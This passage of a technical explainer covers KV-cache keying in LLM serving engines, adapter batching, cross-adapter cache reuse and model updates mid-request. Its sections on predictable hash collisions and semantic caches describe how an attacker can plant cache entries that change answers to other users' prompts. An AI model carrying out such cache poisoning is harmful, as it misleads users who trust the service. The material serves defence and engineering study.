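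### Which cached text does the damage

The comparisons above vary the adapters or weights along with the cached state. To isolate the effect of the cached state, Song and colleagues kept the reviews, model and adapters fixed and varied only how much of the prompt came from the other adapter's cache. Accuracy was 0.92 with no foreign tokens and 0.76 with 33, about a quarter of the cacheable prefix. It stayed roughly level as the number rose to all 220 tokens. A short run of foreign tokens therefore caused nearly all the loss in accuracy, so limiting how many a server loads would not be a useful precaution.

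Shared prefixes shorter than one chunk are an exception and never collide, because connectors store tokens in fixed-size chunks (128 tokens in several of these tests). Standing instructions in production are usually several hundred tokens long, which is enough to collide.

Foreign state did little harm when it covered text on which the two versions agreed. In one test, a base model filled the store before its instruction-tuned sibling used it. The sibling loaded foreign state for 18 of 20 prompts and scored 0.94, the same as without it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 96% of requests loaded foreign state, but accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.71, a difference that could be due to chance. The cache held only the question, about 70 tokens, and the model that loaded it did all the reasoning itself.

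For the bank, this means a minor update would probably alter wording more than substance. The danger is greatest when the operator has updated the model specifically to change how it treats the standing instructions, for instance because the old version misread the rule on overdraft fees. The update may then appear not to have worked.

### How often collisions happen

Song and colleagues could not measure how often requests in production load state from another model version, because published traffic records do not show which version produced which cache entry. They instead constructed traffic in which 16-bit and 8-bit servers shared eight system prompts. When the seeding server had filled the store with every prefix and the retrieving server's local cache was empty, 167 of 200 requests (83.5%) loaded the other version's state, compared with 3 of 200 (1.5%) when each kind of server had its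 own warm local cache.

Routing largely determines where a service falls between these bounds. In a fleet of four servers with 32 system prompts, 10% of requests loaded foreign state when they were spread evenly across the servers. Sticky routing, which sends similar traffic to the same server, almost eliminated these loads. In a separate series, the rate under uniform spreading rose from 3% with 8 prompts to 16% with 128, because the local caches overflowed and sent more requests to the store. With 128 prompts, the rate still reached 4% under sticky routing. These figures measure loads of foreign state, not wrong answers, and they come from a mix of weight precisions, which caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

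The problem is worse during updates because the old version has already filled the store. In a simulated rollout with a quarter of traffic on the new version, 24% of requests fetched stale state and accuracy was 0.87, against 0.92 with corrected keys. With three quarters of traffic on the new version, accuracy was 0.89 against 0.94. A server that joined midway did worst, with accuracy of 0.73 against 0.92. Its local cache was empty, so all 100 of its requests loaded the old version's state. An operator who checks only the fleet's average could miss this, since a new server is a small part of the fleet and improves as its cache fills.

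All these servers ran on single machines with a separate cache process, so the tests did not cover fleets spread across many hosts. The vLLM tests used release 0.9.2, and operators using a newer release should repeat them. The finding that the keys omit certain fields is more certain than any of the rates, because it follows from the code, and the collisions were reproduced on both engines.

### The provenance contract

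To define what a correct key must do, Song and colleagues propose a *KV provenance contract* with two rules. Let x be a sequence of tokens, and let c₁ and c₂ be two configurations, including the adapter, checkpoint, precision, KV format and salt. The first rule is

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⟹ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

If two configurations compute different keys and values for the same text, their entries must have different cache keys. The other rule concerns permission:

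¬ShareAllowed(c₁, c₂) ⟹ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

If two configurations are not allowed to share cache entries, their cache keys must differ even when the stored vectors would be identical. The key should therefore include the salt, although it doesn't affect the computation.

The contract also requires each field to have a stable identity. Different values must have different identities, and every server must derive the same identity for the same value. Otherwise, a system could satisfy the other two rules by giving every request a random key, and nothing would ever match.

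The researchers build the key as

Key(x, c) = f(x, H(enc(id₁, …, idₙ))),

where id₁ to idₙ are the identities of the fields, enc joins them into one string, H is a hash function, and f is the connector's existing method of building a key. The function enc writes each field's length before its content. If it simply joined the fields, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same string as "a" followed by "bc", and two configurations could collide. With lengths, the strings are 2:ab1:c and 1:a2:bc.

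The rules cover only declared fields. If a future engine adds a setting that affects the vectors and nobody declares it, the key will omit it. The preprint includes a test that varies one declared field at a time and checks whether the key changes.

### Why names, paths and local numbers fail

A model's name is a poor way to identify its version because operators deliberately keep the name constant across updates. File paths have the same weakness. When Song and colleagues replaced a checkpoint under an unchanged name on SGLang, the new version loaded the old version's state for 960 of about 995 tokens. Giving the new version a distinct name reduced this to zero. An operator who cannot modify the connector can still prevent such reuse by giving each version its own internal name or cache namespace and never reusing one.

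Engines often number adapters in the order they load them, so one server may assign 1 to a French adapter while another assigns it to an English one. If the shared cache key includes these numbers, the two adapters' keys could collide, and servers that number the French adapter differently could not share its cache entries.

SGLang 0.5.20 shows both kinds of error. For adapters loaded at launch, it derives the handle from the name and path, so an adapter with new weights but the same name and path received the old adapter's state for all 5,376 prefix tokens. For adapters loaded later, it generates a random handle, so two servers with identical adapters shared no state.

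A hash of the adapter's content avoids both problems. The researchers' SGLang version hashes the name, data type, shape and bytes of each matrix in the adapter, plus the settings that affect its behaviour. Their vLLM version uses the adapter's name instead, so it is safe only if operators never reuse a name for new weights.

The key needs the number format that the server actually uses, which the launch settings may not show. Many engines accept "auto" as the format and choose the actual one when they start. Two servers with the same launch command may then store values in different formats, and a server launched with "auto" may use the same format as one launched with "bfloat16".

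### Looking up and storing under the same key

In vLLM, the scheduler looks for an entry in the shared store before prefill, and the worker that runs the model saves new entries there afterwards. The scheduler has the adapter's name and the salt, but the worker's copy of the request does not reliably contain them.

If a developer adds the salt only to the lookup, the scheduler searches for salted keys while the worker stores entries under unsalted ones. Salted requests can no longer read each other's entries, so a test for leaks between them passes. But they can't find their own entries either, so the cache doesn't help them. This produces a low hit rate but no error. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by carrying the adapter's identity and the salt in the request record, so that the scheduler and worker derive the key from the same values.

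The storage format can also limit the length of a key. LMCache packs its key into a 150-byte field, which a long file path plus a hash could exceed. The researchers replaced the path with a fixed-length hash and wrote the 128-bit digest of the request's fields in 22 characters, so a typical key takes 89 characters however long the path is.

### What correct keys cost

Adding the extra fields to the key eliminated every unsafe case that Song and colleagues had identified, and servers with matching configurations still shared their entries. On vLLM, the median time to first token for a cache hit was 36.4 ms with the extra fields and 36.7 ms without them. On SGLang, the mean rose by 0.34 ms, less than the roughly 3 ms difference between repeated runs of the same setup. Throughput did not change measurably.

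Hashing the weights takes time at start-up. A 40 MB adapter took 1.06 seconds when the server first read it, and a checkpoint with 0.5 billion parameters took 1.35 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to size, a 140 GB checkpoint would take about three minutes. An operator can compute the hash once, when it publishes the checkpoint, instead of on each server.

The main drawback of correct keys is that they use more storage. In a test with twelve prefixes, the store took 214 MB with the old keys however many configurations shared it, because it kept one copy of each prefix and served it to all of them. With correct keys, the store grew from 214 MB for one configuration to 428, 642 and 856 MB for two, three and four. Two versions in a rollout can therefore need up to twice the space for the prefixes they share.

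If the store lacks that space, performance suffers. Once the separate copies exceeded a fixed limit, servers kept evicting entries they would soon need again. Time to first token rose from 24 to 65 ms, and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. The operator should enlarge the store before the rollout or accept slower service until the old version is gone.

### Checking identity on reading

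*Identity-safe reuse*, from a small caching project called QuillCache, describes a store that labels each block with its model, tokenizer, adapter and tenant, and serves it only to requests with the same label. In the project's own test, where many identities shared one popular prefix, a cache keyed on text alone served 12,000 unsafe hits out of 12,400, and adding the label check reduced unsafe hits to zero.

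An operator learns more from a refusal than from an ordinary miss, because a refusal means that versions or tenants are competing for the same text. But the example also returns the number of refusals to the client. A tenant who submits a document and sees a refusal learns, without measuring timing, that another identity has already stored it, so the count belongs in an internal log. The label also omits the precision of the weights and the KV format, so keys would still collide in a mixed-precision fleet.

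### Predictable hash collisions

A key can contain every necessary field and still fail if two different inputs produce the same hash. vLLM's key had this weakness until early 2025 because it used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but was not designed to resist deliberate collisions. The first block of a prompt has no parent, so vLLM passed Python's empty value, None, in place of a parent hash. GitHub's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-25183, explains that Python 3.12 gave None a constant hash. Anyone could then predict vLLM's cache keys and prepare a prompt whose key matched another prompt's.

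GitHub rates the severity as low and estimates that an accidental collision would occur about once in a trillion requests. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183*.

Later experiments make the flaw look more serious. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a security-conference paper, reports that two processor cores took about half an hour to find a collision with a chosen prompt. On the researchers' test server, a cache entry planted using the collision then changed the answers to later requests that contained the genuine prompt. The attacker has to know that prompt, share a cache with the victim, and store the planted entry while the genuine one is absent. The first condition is often easy to meet, because many companies' system prompts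 are public or easy to guess.

vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by starting its hashes from a value that changes each time the server runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists no workaround, so operators of older releases have to upgrade. According to vLLM, release 0.11 went further and made SHA-256 the default. This is a cryptographic hash, for which Wu and colleagues estimate that finding any collision would take about 2¹²⁸ computations. The extra work is small: in *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a contributor measured 3.64 ms for 50,000 tokens with SHA-256 and 0.83 ms with the built-in hash.

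Servers that share a cache tier need to start from a common secret value. If each starts from its own random value, they derive different keys for the same text and cannot share cache entries. The default SHA-256 option may also produce different hashes under different versions of Python or vLLM, so vLLM recommends sha256_cbor when keys must match across environments.

Upgrading the engine does not necessarily upgrade the connector. LMCache has its own setting for the hash algorithm, and vLLM's filesystem store used MD5 when Song and colleagues examined it. Wu and colleagues consider MD5 too weak for this purpose.

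Information can also be lost before the hash function runs. In the release that Wu and colleagues tested, vLLM identified an image by its pixel data without its dimensions. Two images with the same data but different widths and heights therefore had the same key, and the model could reuse its processing of one for the other. vLLM has since added the dimensions. Because equal inputs always give equal hashes, changing the hash function could not have prevented this error and cannot make up for a missing checkpoint or adapter field.

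### Caches that return whole answers

Some applications place another cache in front of the model. A *response cache* stores finished answers and returns one when the same question is repeated. A *semantic cache* also returns a stored answer when a question is similar to an earlier one. It converts each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stored questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default in the open-source GPTCache, the application returns the stored answer without running the model.

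Suppose a customer asked the bank's old assistant what an overdraft costs, and the cache kept the answer. After the update, another customer asks how high the overdraft fee is. The questions are similar enough that the cache returns the old version's answer word for word. Even perfect KV cache keys would not prevent this, because the request never reaches the inference engine. Wu and colleagues did not test a model update, but this outcome follows from the design whenever the cache compares only the questions and the operator does not clear it.

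The experiments tested whether a user could plant misleading answers for others. At GPTCache's default threshold, an average of 66% of ordinary customer questions retrieved a planted entry. Having a small language model check each match reduced this to 27%, and a stricter threshold also helped. Neither measure would stop the cache from returning an old version's answer, because the new question means the same thing as the cached one.

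The remedy is to give each model version its own *namespace*, a separate section of the cache that only that version can read. The namespace must identify the version as exactly as a KV cache key does. A name like "support-assistant" would stay the same after the update, so the new version would read the old one's answers. A finished answer also depends on settings that do not affect the prompt's keys and values, such as how randomly the model chooses its words, so the namespace should include these too. Before comparing versions in a trial release, the operator should check that they have separate namespaces. Otherwise, some answers credited to the new version will have come from the old one.

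### A worked key

For the bank's instructions, a key that follows the provenance contract could have these fields:

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | SHA-256 over all tokens up to the end of the chunk | The server loads vectors for different text |
| Model and GPU | support-assistant, GPU 0 of 2 | A GPU loads another GPU's part of the vectors |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weight files | The new version reads the old one's state |
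| Weight precision | 8-bit | Compressed and full-precision copies mix |
| KV format | bfloat16 and its memory layout, as actually in use | The server misreads the numbers or cannot load them |
| Adapter | Hash of its weights and settings | One adapter's state changes another's answers |
| Salt | A secret value for the bank | Other tenants can test for the bank's prompts |

The cache key doesn't need a separate field for the tokenizer. The model computes on token IDs, so the same IDs and weights give the same vectors whatever text the IDs came from.

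When a server starts, it hashes the checkpoint, weight precision and KV format into a *worker digest*, which stays the same until it stops. For each request, it hashes the adapter and the salt into a *request digest*. The old version's key for the instructions could then be

support-assistant · GPU 0 of 2 · a41c · 77e0 · 9f3a,

where a41c is the worker digest, 77e0 the request digest, and 9f3a the hash of the tokens. (Real digests are much longer.) The new version has the same name, adapter, salt and instructions but different weights, so its key is

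support-assistant · GPU 0 of 2 · d205 · 77e0 · 9f3a.

The first new server finds no entry under this key, processes the instructions once, and stores the result for the other new servers. A different bank with the same instructions and model would have a different request digest and could not find either entry. If the update goes badly and the operator returns to the old checkpoint, the servers derive a41c again and can reuse any earlier entries the store has not evicted.

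## Serving several adapters on one base model

The cache key has to identify the adapter because many adapters often run in one process and share one copy of the base weights. The engine also has to apply the right adapter to each request, even when requests for different adapters run in the same batch.

### What an adapter changes

A LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices that the operator trains while W stays fixed. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, which is less than 1% of W.

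For a token vector x, the layer now computes xW + xBA. In the earlier toy example, x was (1, 2), the key weights were 0.5 and 0.25, and the key was 1.0. Suppose a law firm's adapter changes the two weights by +0.2 and +0.1, which adds 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the key. A retailer's adapter changes them by −0.2 and −0.1, which subtracts 0.4. The same token has a key of 1.4 for the law firm and 0.6 for the retailer.

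To see what this does to attention, suppose the current query is 2. The token scores 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 under the law firm's adapter and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 under the retailer's. If the only other token in the context scores 2.0, the first token's share of the attention is

e^2.8 / (e^2.8 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.69 or e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.31.

If the retailer's request loaded the law firm's key, the model would give this token more than twice the weight it should.

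An adapter changes the cache even if it leaves the key and value matrices alone. If it alters only the queries, the first layer's keys and values stay the same, but the layer's output changes, and that output is the next layer's input. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activated LoRA* that the engine therefore has to pass the whole input through every layer again after switching adapters, including layers the adapter does not modify.

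### Different adapters in one batch

The simplest way to run an adapter is to compute W + BA once and use the result as an ordinary weight matrix. This adds no work per token, but the merged matrix serves only one adapter. To switch adapters, the engine has to subtract the old BA and add the new one while requests for other adapters wait.

Two systems from late 2023 made mixed batches practical by computing the two terms separately. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) computes xW for the whole batch in one multiplication and then adds each request's own xBA. Its GPU code groups requests by adapter and records where each group ends. If a batch holds three tokens for the law firm and two for the retailer, the GPU computes xW for all five, the law firm's xBA for tokens 1 to 3, and the retailer's xBA for tokens 4 and 5.

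Batching raises throughput so much because decode leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. Chen and colleagues found that raising the batch from 1 to 32 short sequences lengthened a decode step only from 11 to 13 ms. They report 12 times the throughput of the serving systems they compared against, with 2 ms of extra delay per token. Those systems could not batch different adapters, so the figure overstates the gain over a current engine.

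*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2023) focuses on memory. It stores all adapters in the host's memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. On the GPU, adapter weights and KV caches share one pool of small pages. Each page holds a single vector, so a 1,000-token cache tensor takes 1,000 pages and a rank-16 adapter matrix takes 16. The system served thousands of adapters on one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM's basic adapter support at the time.

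The shared pool also makes a bookkeeping error more serious, because a page that held the law firm's conversation may hold the retailer's adapter weights a moment later. If the engine looked up the wrong page, it could use conversation data as weights.

Mixed batches are now routine in engines such as vLLM. Later systems mostly change where adapters are stored and how the GPU groups them. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes Chameleon, which caches adapters in GPU memory to avoid reloading them, and dLoRA, which merges adapters into the base model when that is faster and moves requests between servers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that requests can still be batched through the base weights, but different users' adapters cannot be applied in the same multiplication.

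None of this arithmetic mixes one customer's adapter with another's, provided the engine matches each row of the batch to the right adapter.

### How the wrong adapter gets applied

In *EdgeLoRA* (2025), the engine matches requests to their adapters at each adapted layer. It maps adapter IDs to positions in the batch, gathers the rows for each adapter, multiplies them by that adapter's weights, and scatters the results back to their original positions. An error in the map would give a request another customer's adapter.

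Such an error can arise when an engine keeps active adapters in a limited number of *slots* in GPU memory and each request refers to its adapter by slot number. Suppose the law firm's adapter is in slot 3. If the engine evicts it to make room for the retailer's adapter while a law firm request still points to slot 3, the rest of the answer comes from the retailer's adapter. The text may be fluent, and the error may disappear when someone repeats the request, because it occurs only when there are more active adapters than slots.

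The prefix cache can make a *wrong-slot error* last longer. If the error happens during prefill, the engine computes vectors with the retailer's adapter but stores them under the law firm's ID. Later law firm requests load those vectors even though their slot is correct. Checking the cache key can't detect the problem because the key contains the ID of the adapter that should have run. To prevent this, the engine should keep an adapter in its slot until every request that uses it has finished, and look up the slot from the adapter's identity at each step. After fixing such a bug, the operator must also clear the cache, including any shared tier.

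A *duplicate name* causes a more consistent error. Suppose the law firm and the retailer each register an adapter called "support". Depending on the engine, the later registration may fail, replace the earlier adapter or have no effect. In the last two cases, one customer gets responses from the other's adapter from then on. If two servers loaded the adapters in different orders, the responses also depend on which server the router picks. The engine should reject a name that is already in use. Internally, the operator should identify each adapter by its tenant and a hash of its weights, and have the router map the customer's chosen name to that identifier.

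A *file is replaced in place* when the operator trains a better adapter and saves it over the old one. Running servers keep using the weights in their memory, but a server that restarts, or that evicts the adapter and later reloads it, picks up the new file. Answers then change unpredictably on some servers and not others, with no deployment in the log. The cache can also combine the two releases, as Song and colleagues saw on SGLang. Operators can avoid these problems by saving each release under a new path, never overwriting an adapter file, and having the server check the file's hash whenever it loads one. They can then move traffic from one release to the next with an ordinary rollout.

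### Why operators want adapters to share

Correct separation takes a lot of computation and memory when several adapters read the same long text. Suppose a coding assistant has one adapter that finds the relevant files, one that edits them and one that writes tests. All three read the same codebase, but each has to process it from the beginning and store its own cache. Wang and colleagues calculate that the cache for a 32,000-token context on Llama3-8B takes 4 GB per adapter, or 64 GB for sixteen adapters. When they increased the number of concurrent workflows from one to eight, each with its own adapters, throughput fell by about 90%.

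Letting every adapter load every other adapter's cache works poorly. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested full reuse on eight pairs of models, each pair derived from the same base. In most pairs, the receiving model lost more than half its score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Three designs are meant to keep the savings from reuse without this loss. They differ in whether the shared state is exactly what the receiving adapter would have computed.

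### Activated LoRA

Greenewald and colleagues change the adapter itself. An Activated LoRA adapter has no effect until a short *activation sequence* appears in the prompt. If that sequence starts at token t, the keys are

k_i = x_i W for i < t, and k_i = x_i (W + BA) for i ≥ t,

and the same rule applies to queries and values. In the toy case, a token before the activation point has a key of 1.0 under both the law firm's adapter and the retailer's. The same token after that point has a key of 1.4 or 0.6.

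Before the activation point, every layer produces exactly what the base model would have produced, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the adapter has not acted on any of them. The adapter can therefore load the base model's cache, the base model can load entries the adapter computed before activation, and several adapters can share one copy. Only that adapter can reuse state from after the activation point. If the adapter writes a verdict on an answer and the base model needs the verdict as input, the base model has to process those tokens itself.

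Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built this into vLLM in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. Their version leaves the adapter's ID out of the hash for blocks before the activation point and includes it for blocks after. A block that spans the activation point needs the ID, so the adapter has to process that block's context tokens itself.

Within the model, a mask selects the base output for tokens before the activation point and the adapted output for the rest. If the engine placed the activation point too early, it could store adapted vectors as base state, and the base model and all other adapters would then load them.

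The gain grows with the length of the shared text. In one pipeline, the base model wrote an answer and an adapter evaluated it in 16 tokens. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the evaluation finished up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its time to first token fell by a factor of more than 100. These figures cover only the evaluation step, so the pipeline as a whole gained less. Li and colleagues used random adapters and prompts, which is enough to measure speed but not quality.

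An operator cannot convert an ordinary adapter to this design and has to train a new one. Ordinary LoRA can learn to store task-specific information in the prompt's keys and values, but an activated adapter has to use those computed by the base model. The evidence on quality comes from the original paper, in which Greenewald and colleagues found that an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate.

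Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA. Individual results varied widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 86% to 35% on a Hindi sentence task but rose from 52% to 89% on a question-writing task. The researchers attribute the variation to small datasets and a limited search for training settings. The average is therefore a poor guide for an operator interested in a particular task. A steadier comparison comes from a detector for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, tested on 3,282 prompts. It caught 86.3% of the attempts as an activated adapter and 89.8% as an ordinary one.

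### ForkKV

ForkKV, by Wang and colleagues, keeps ordinary adapters and splits the cache. A key is xW + (xB)A, so ForkKV stores xW once for all adapters and the much shorter vector xB separately for each. When the model needs the full key, the GPU multiplies xB by A and adds the result to xW in its fast on-chip memory, so it never has to store a full copy of the cache for each adapter.

For N adapters of rank r and keys of length n, the split cache takes

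1/N + r/n

of the space that separate caches would. With sixteen adapters, rank 16 and keys of 1,024 numbers, this is 1/16 + 1/64, or about 8%. The 64 GB in the earlier example shrinks to 5 GB.

The split is exact only in the first layer, where x is the same for every adapter. After that, each adapter has changed x in its own way, but they all use the xW that the first of them stored. Suppose that in a later layer the law firm's x is (1.1, 2) and the retailer's is (0.9, 2). With the toy weights, xW is 1.05 for the law firm and 0.95 for the retailer. If the law firm's request came first, the retailer's key starts from 1.05 and is 0.1 too high. The design relies on this contamination staying small.

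In the published tests it did, as these scores out of 100 show:

| Model | Task | Separate caches | ForkKV | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | HotpotQA | 57.63 | 57.17 | 54.02 |
| Llama3-8B | Tool calls | 39.77 | 38.17 | 17.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 57.14 | 56.37 | 55.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool calls | 92.28 | 91.52 | 90.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 70.91 | 70.66 | 68.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool calls | 94.56 | 94.16 | 93.66 |

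ForkKV lost 0.71 points on average and 1.6 at worst. Full sharing lost 5.4 points on average, but the loss varied widely between models. On one tool-calling task, the largest model lost less than one point under full sharing, while Llama3-8B lost more than half its score. An operator who tested only the Qwen models might have concluded that full sharing was nearly harmless.

ForkKV's throughput was 1.25 to 3.04 times that of vLLM and SGLang when agents worked one after another, and 1.68 to 2.60 times when they worked in parallel, because it fits more contexts into memory. With only four sequential workflows, memory was plentiful, and the extra work of rebuilding keys made ForkKV slower than the other two engines. The tests ran on L40 and RTX 5000 cards. GPUs with more memory would probably need a heavier load before ForkKV became faster.

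The published design suits adapters that all belong to one owner. It looks up the shared part by tokens alone, with no tenant field, so two customers who send the same text would find each other's entries. In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) independently proposed a similar split into shared and adapter-specific parts.

### DroidSpeak

ForkKV depends on the small matrices of LoRA, but DroidSpeak also works between fully fine-tuned models that share an architecture and a base model. The receiving model loads another model's cache for most layers and recomputes the rest with its own weights.

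To find out which layers matter, Liu and colleagues had the receiving model reuse one layer's cache at a time and recompute all the others. On average, only 11% of layers caused a large loss of accuracy when reused. These layers were often scattered through the model, and recomputing them alone worked badly. To resume computation after skipped layers, the receiving model needs the next layer's input for every token. It has not computed that input, so it uses the other model's, and each substitution introduces an error that carries into later layers. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes one continuous group, such as layers 16 to 27, including the less sensitive layers in between.

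The result is approximate whenever the receiver reuses a layer that the other model's changes have affected. The operator chooses the group by testing candidates on sample prompts. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used 50 contexts from HotpotQA and accepted a loss of up to 5% of the receiver's original score. When they applied one pair's profile to other datasets, scores differed by up to 4 points from those with a profile made for that dataset. They warn that quality may fall if real traffic drifts from the samples.

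With DroidSpeak, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times faster than with full recomputation, and throughput rose by up to four times. The researchers call the loss of quality negligible, which is fair for the tasks they measured, but they did choose to accept some loss. When Jeon and colleagues set up DroidSpeak for LoRA agents as a baseline, they recomputed 11 of 32 layers in one model and 12 of 36 in another.

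Profiling becomes a burden as the number of adapters grows. Profiling one pair of 32-layer models took three hours on an A100 GPU, and the resulting profile covers cache reuse in one direction only. Ten adapters that all reuse one another's caches would need 90 profiles, or 270 GPU-hours. If they reuse only the base model's cache, ten profiles are enough. Testing layers two at a time cuts the work to about a third. A new release of an adapter changes its weights, so the operator should repeat its profiles.

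### When adapters may share a cache

Two adapters should have separate caches unless the operator can justify sharing in this order:

1. If the adapters' owners may not share state, their keys must differ, as the provenance contract requires.
2. If they may share, and no adapter acted on any token up to the end of a block, they can use the base model's entry for that block. The checkpoint, weight precision and KV format must also match.
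3. If an adapter did act on those tokens, the caches stay separate unless the operator has tested the receiving adapter on its own task and accepts the measured loss.

Activated LoRA meets the second condition before its activation point. An engine that omits the adapter's ID there should still include the salt.

ForkKV and DroidSpeak fall under the third condition. The test should compare each receiving adapter's answers with those it gives from an empty cache, because a good average across adapters can hide one that fails. Approximate entries also need their own label in the cache key. Otherwise, a request that requires exact state could load vectors that DroidSpeak assembled from two models.

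Under this rule, the law firm and the retailer never share state, even if both paste in the same contract. The coding assistant's three adapters have one owner, so they may share the codebase's state without approximation if the operator trains them as activated adapters. With ordinary LoRA adapters, the operator should consider an approximate design only when memory or prefill time limits the service, and should keep a separate cache for any adapter that fails its test.

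## Replacing a version while requests are running

Correct cache keys prevent a new model version from reusing the old version's entries when the engine looks up a prompt. But a request that is already running needs no lookup, because its attention keys and values are already in the GPU's memory. If the operator loads new weights into that server partway through an answer, the engine uses them to continue from a cache computed with the old weights, without checking a cache key.

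### Weights, cache and scores from one version

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, define the property that an update should preserve. A conversation's state is *version-coherent* when its weights, its KV cache and its scores for the next token all come from one version. These scores, called *logits*, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Huang and colleagues write the state as

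S_v = (φ_v, C_v, ℓ_v),

where φ_v is the adapter at version v, C_v the cache and ℓ_v the scores. The reference is the state that version v would reach by processing the whole conversation from an empty cache. The definition works equally well for a full checkpoint.

It is easy to forget the scores that an engine computes at the end of one step and then uses to pick the next token. If the operator swaps the weights and rebuilds the cache between computing the scores and picking the token, that token still comes from the old version. When a customer has just asked the bank's assistant whether a fee applies, the token may be "Yes" or "No", so the old version would decide the answer.

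A conversation can contain text from several versions, provided the new version computes its own keys and values for the text the old one wrote. Coherence also does not require bit-identical numbers, since GPU programs that add in a different order round differently.

### Four ways to treat a running conversation

The operator can let the old version finish its running requests, which engineers call *draining*. Each answer is then exactly what the old version would have produced, but the old weights have to stay loaded until the longest answer ends. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training workloads in which the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times the median length. If a typical answer takes 20 seconds, a server with a hundred requests may therefore need well over three minutes to drain.

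Another exact method is to discard the cache and process the conversation again with the new weights. On a 3-billion-parameter model and one H200 GPU, Huang and colleagues measured 150 ms for 8,192 tokens and 919 ms for 32,700. Four times as many tokens took six times as long because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. Rebuilding the caches of 32 conversations together, each 8,192 tokens long, took 4.5 seconds. A larger model would take longer.

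The operator can also recompute only some layers, or keep the stale cache and recompute nothing. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for choosing which layers to recompute, and compares these options on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers applied 32 consecutive updates to an adapter in a middle layer and tested the model after each one on questions about 16,000-token texts.

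| Treatment of the old cache | Layers recomputed | Cache work over 32 updates | Mean KL divergence | HotpotQA score | 2WikiMQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 100% | 50.26 s | 0 | 9.41 | 9.40 |
| Recompute every affected layer | 50% | 28.75 s | 0 | 9.41 | 9.40 |
| CacheReforge | 5.44% | 3.42 s | 0.0335 | 9.13 | 9.16 |
| Keep the stale cache | 0% | 0.31 s | 0.4385 | 7.95 | 9.03 |

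KL divergence measures how much the probabilities for the first answer token differ from those of a full recomputation. It is more informative here than the scores, which are out of 100 and low under every treatment.

Recomputing every affected layer gives exact results because the layers below the first updated one do not depend on the update. This saved half the work only because the update began halfway up the model. A new checkpoint normally changes the first layer, as does an adapter that covers all layers, so for most releases this option means recomputing every layer.

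### How far stale caches distort answers

In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues varied the *version gap*, the number of adapter updates since the model computed the cache. The test tasks required the model to trace information through a long text. KL divergence rose from 0.0198 after one update to 0.0749 after 32. By then, training had raised the score with a fresh cache from 53.84% to 58.79%. With the stale cache, the updated model scored 54.75%, a loss of 4.04 of the 4.95 points gained.

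On HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, with updates ten times larger, the divergence stayed below 0.007 for gaps of up to four updates but reached 3.75 and 5.40, respectively, at a gap of 32. The fresh model's HotpotQA score had risen from 7.07% to 16.36%, while the stale one scored 7.01%, slightly below the score before training. An operator who saw only the stale result would conclude that the training had failed. Because the divergence can be small at first and grow large after more updates, a test soon after an update cannot justify keeping a cache indefinitely.

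How much of the cache an update makes stale depends on which part of the model it changes. An update to a layer's attention output or its feed-forward part (the MLP) first affects the next layer's cache, as do adapters that alter only the queries, so such an update in the last layer makes no cached entry stale.

Cao and colleagues tested how much recomputation was necessary on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 72 *update profiles* that combined eight kinds of update with three version gaps and three random seeds. For each profile, they looked for the smallest number of recomputed layers that kept KL divergence at or below 0.05, agreement on the most likely token at 99% or more, and the loss of score within one percentage point. Each profile had only 16 samples, so the 99% threshold in practice required full agreement.

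Of the 72 profiles, 37 needed no recomputation, 18 needed it for some of the affected layers, and 17 needed it for all of them. Even after a single update, 5 of 24 profiles needed all the affected layers recomputed, so a rule such as "recompute after every tenth update" would have failed. In 50 profiles, recomputing more of the cache increased the divergence at some point, because errors in different layers can cancel out and recomputing one layer can remove that cancellation.

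### The bound on KL divergence

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from the layers that remain stale. Suppose a model has N layers, numbered from 0. Let z^(b) be the next-token scores when layers before b have fresh keys and values and layers from b onwards have old ones. With b = N, everything is fresh. Refreshing layer ℓ changes the scores by

v_ℓ = z^(ℓ) − z^(ℓ+1),

and the *tail influence* of the stale layers is the sum of the sizes of these changes:

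T = ‖v_b‖ + ‖v_(b+1)‖ + … + ‖v_(N−1)‖.

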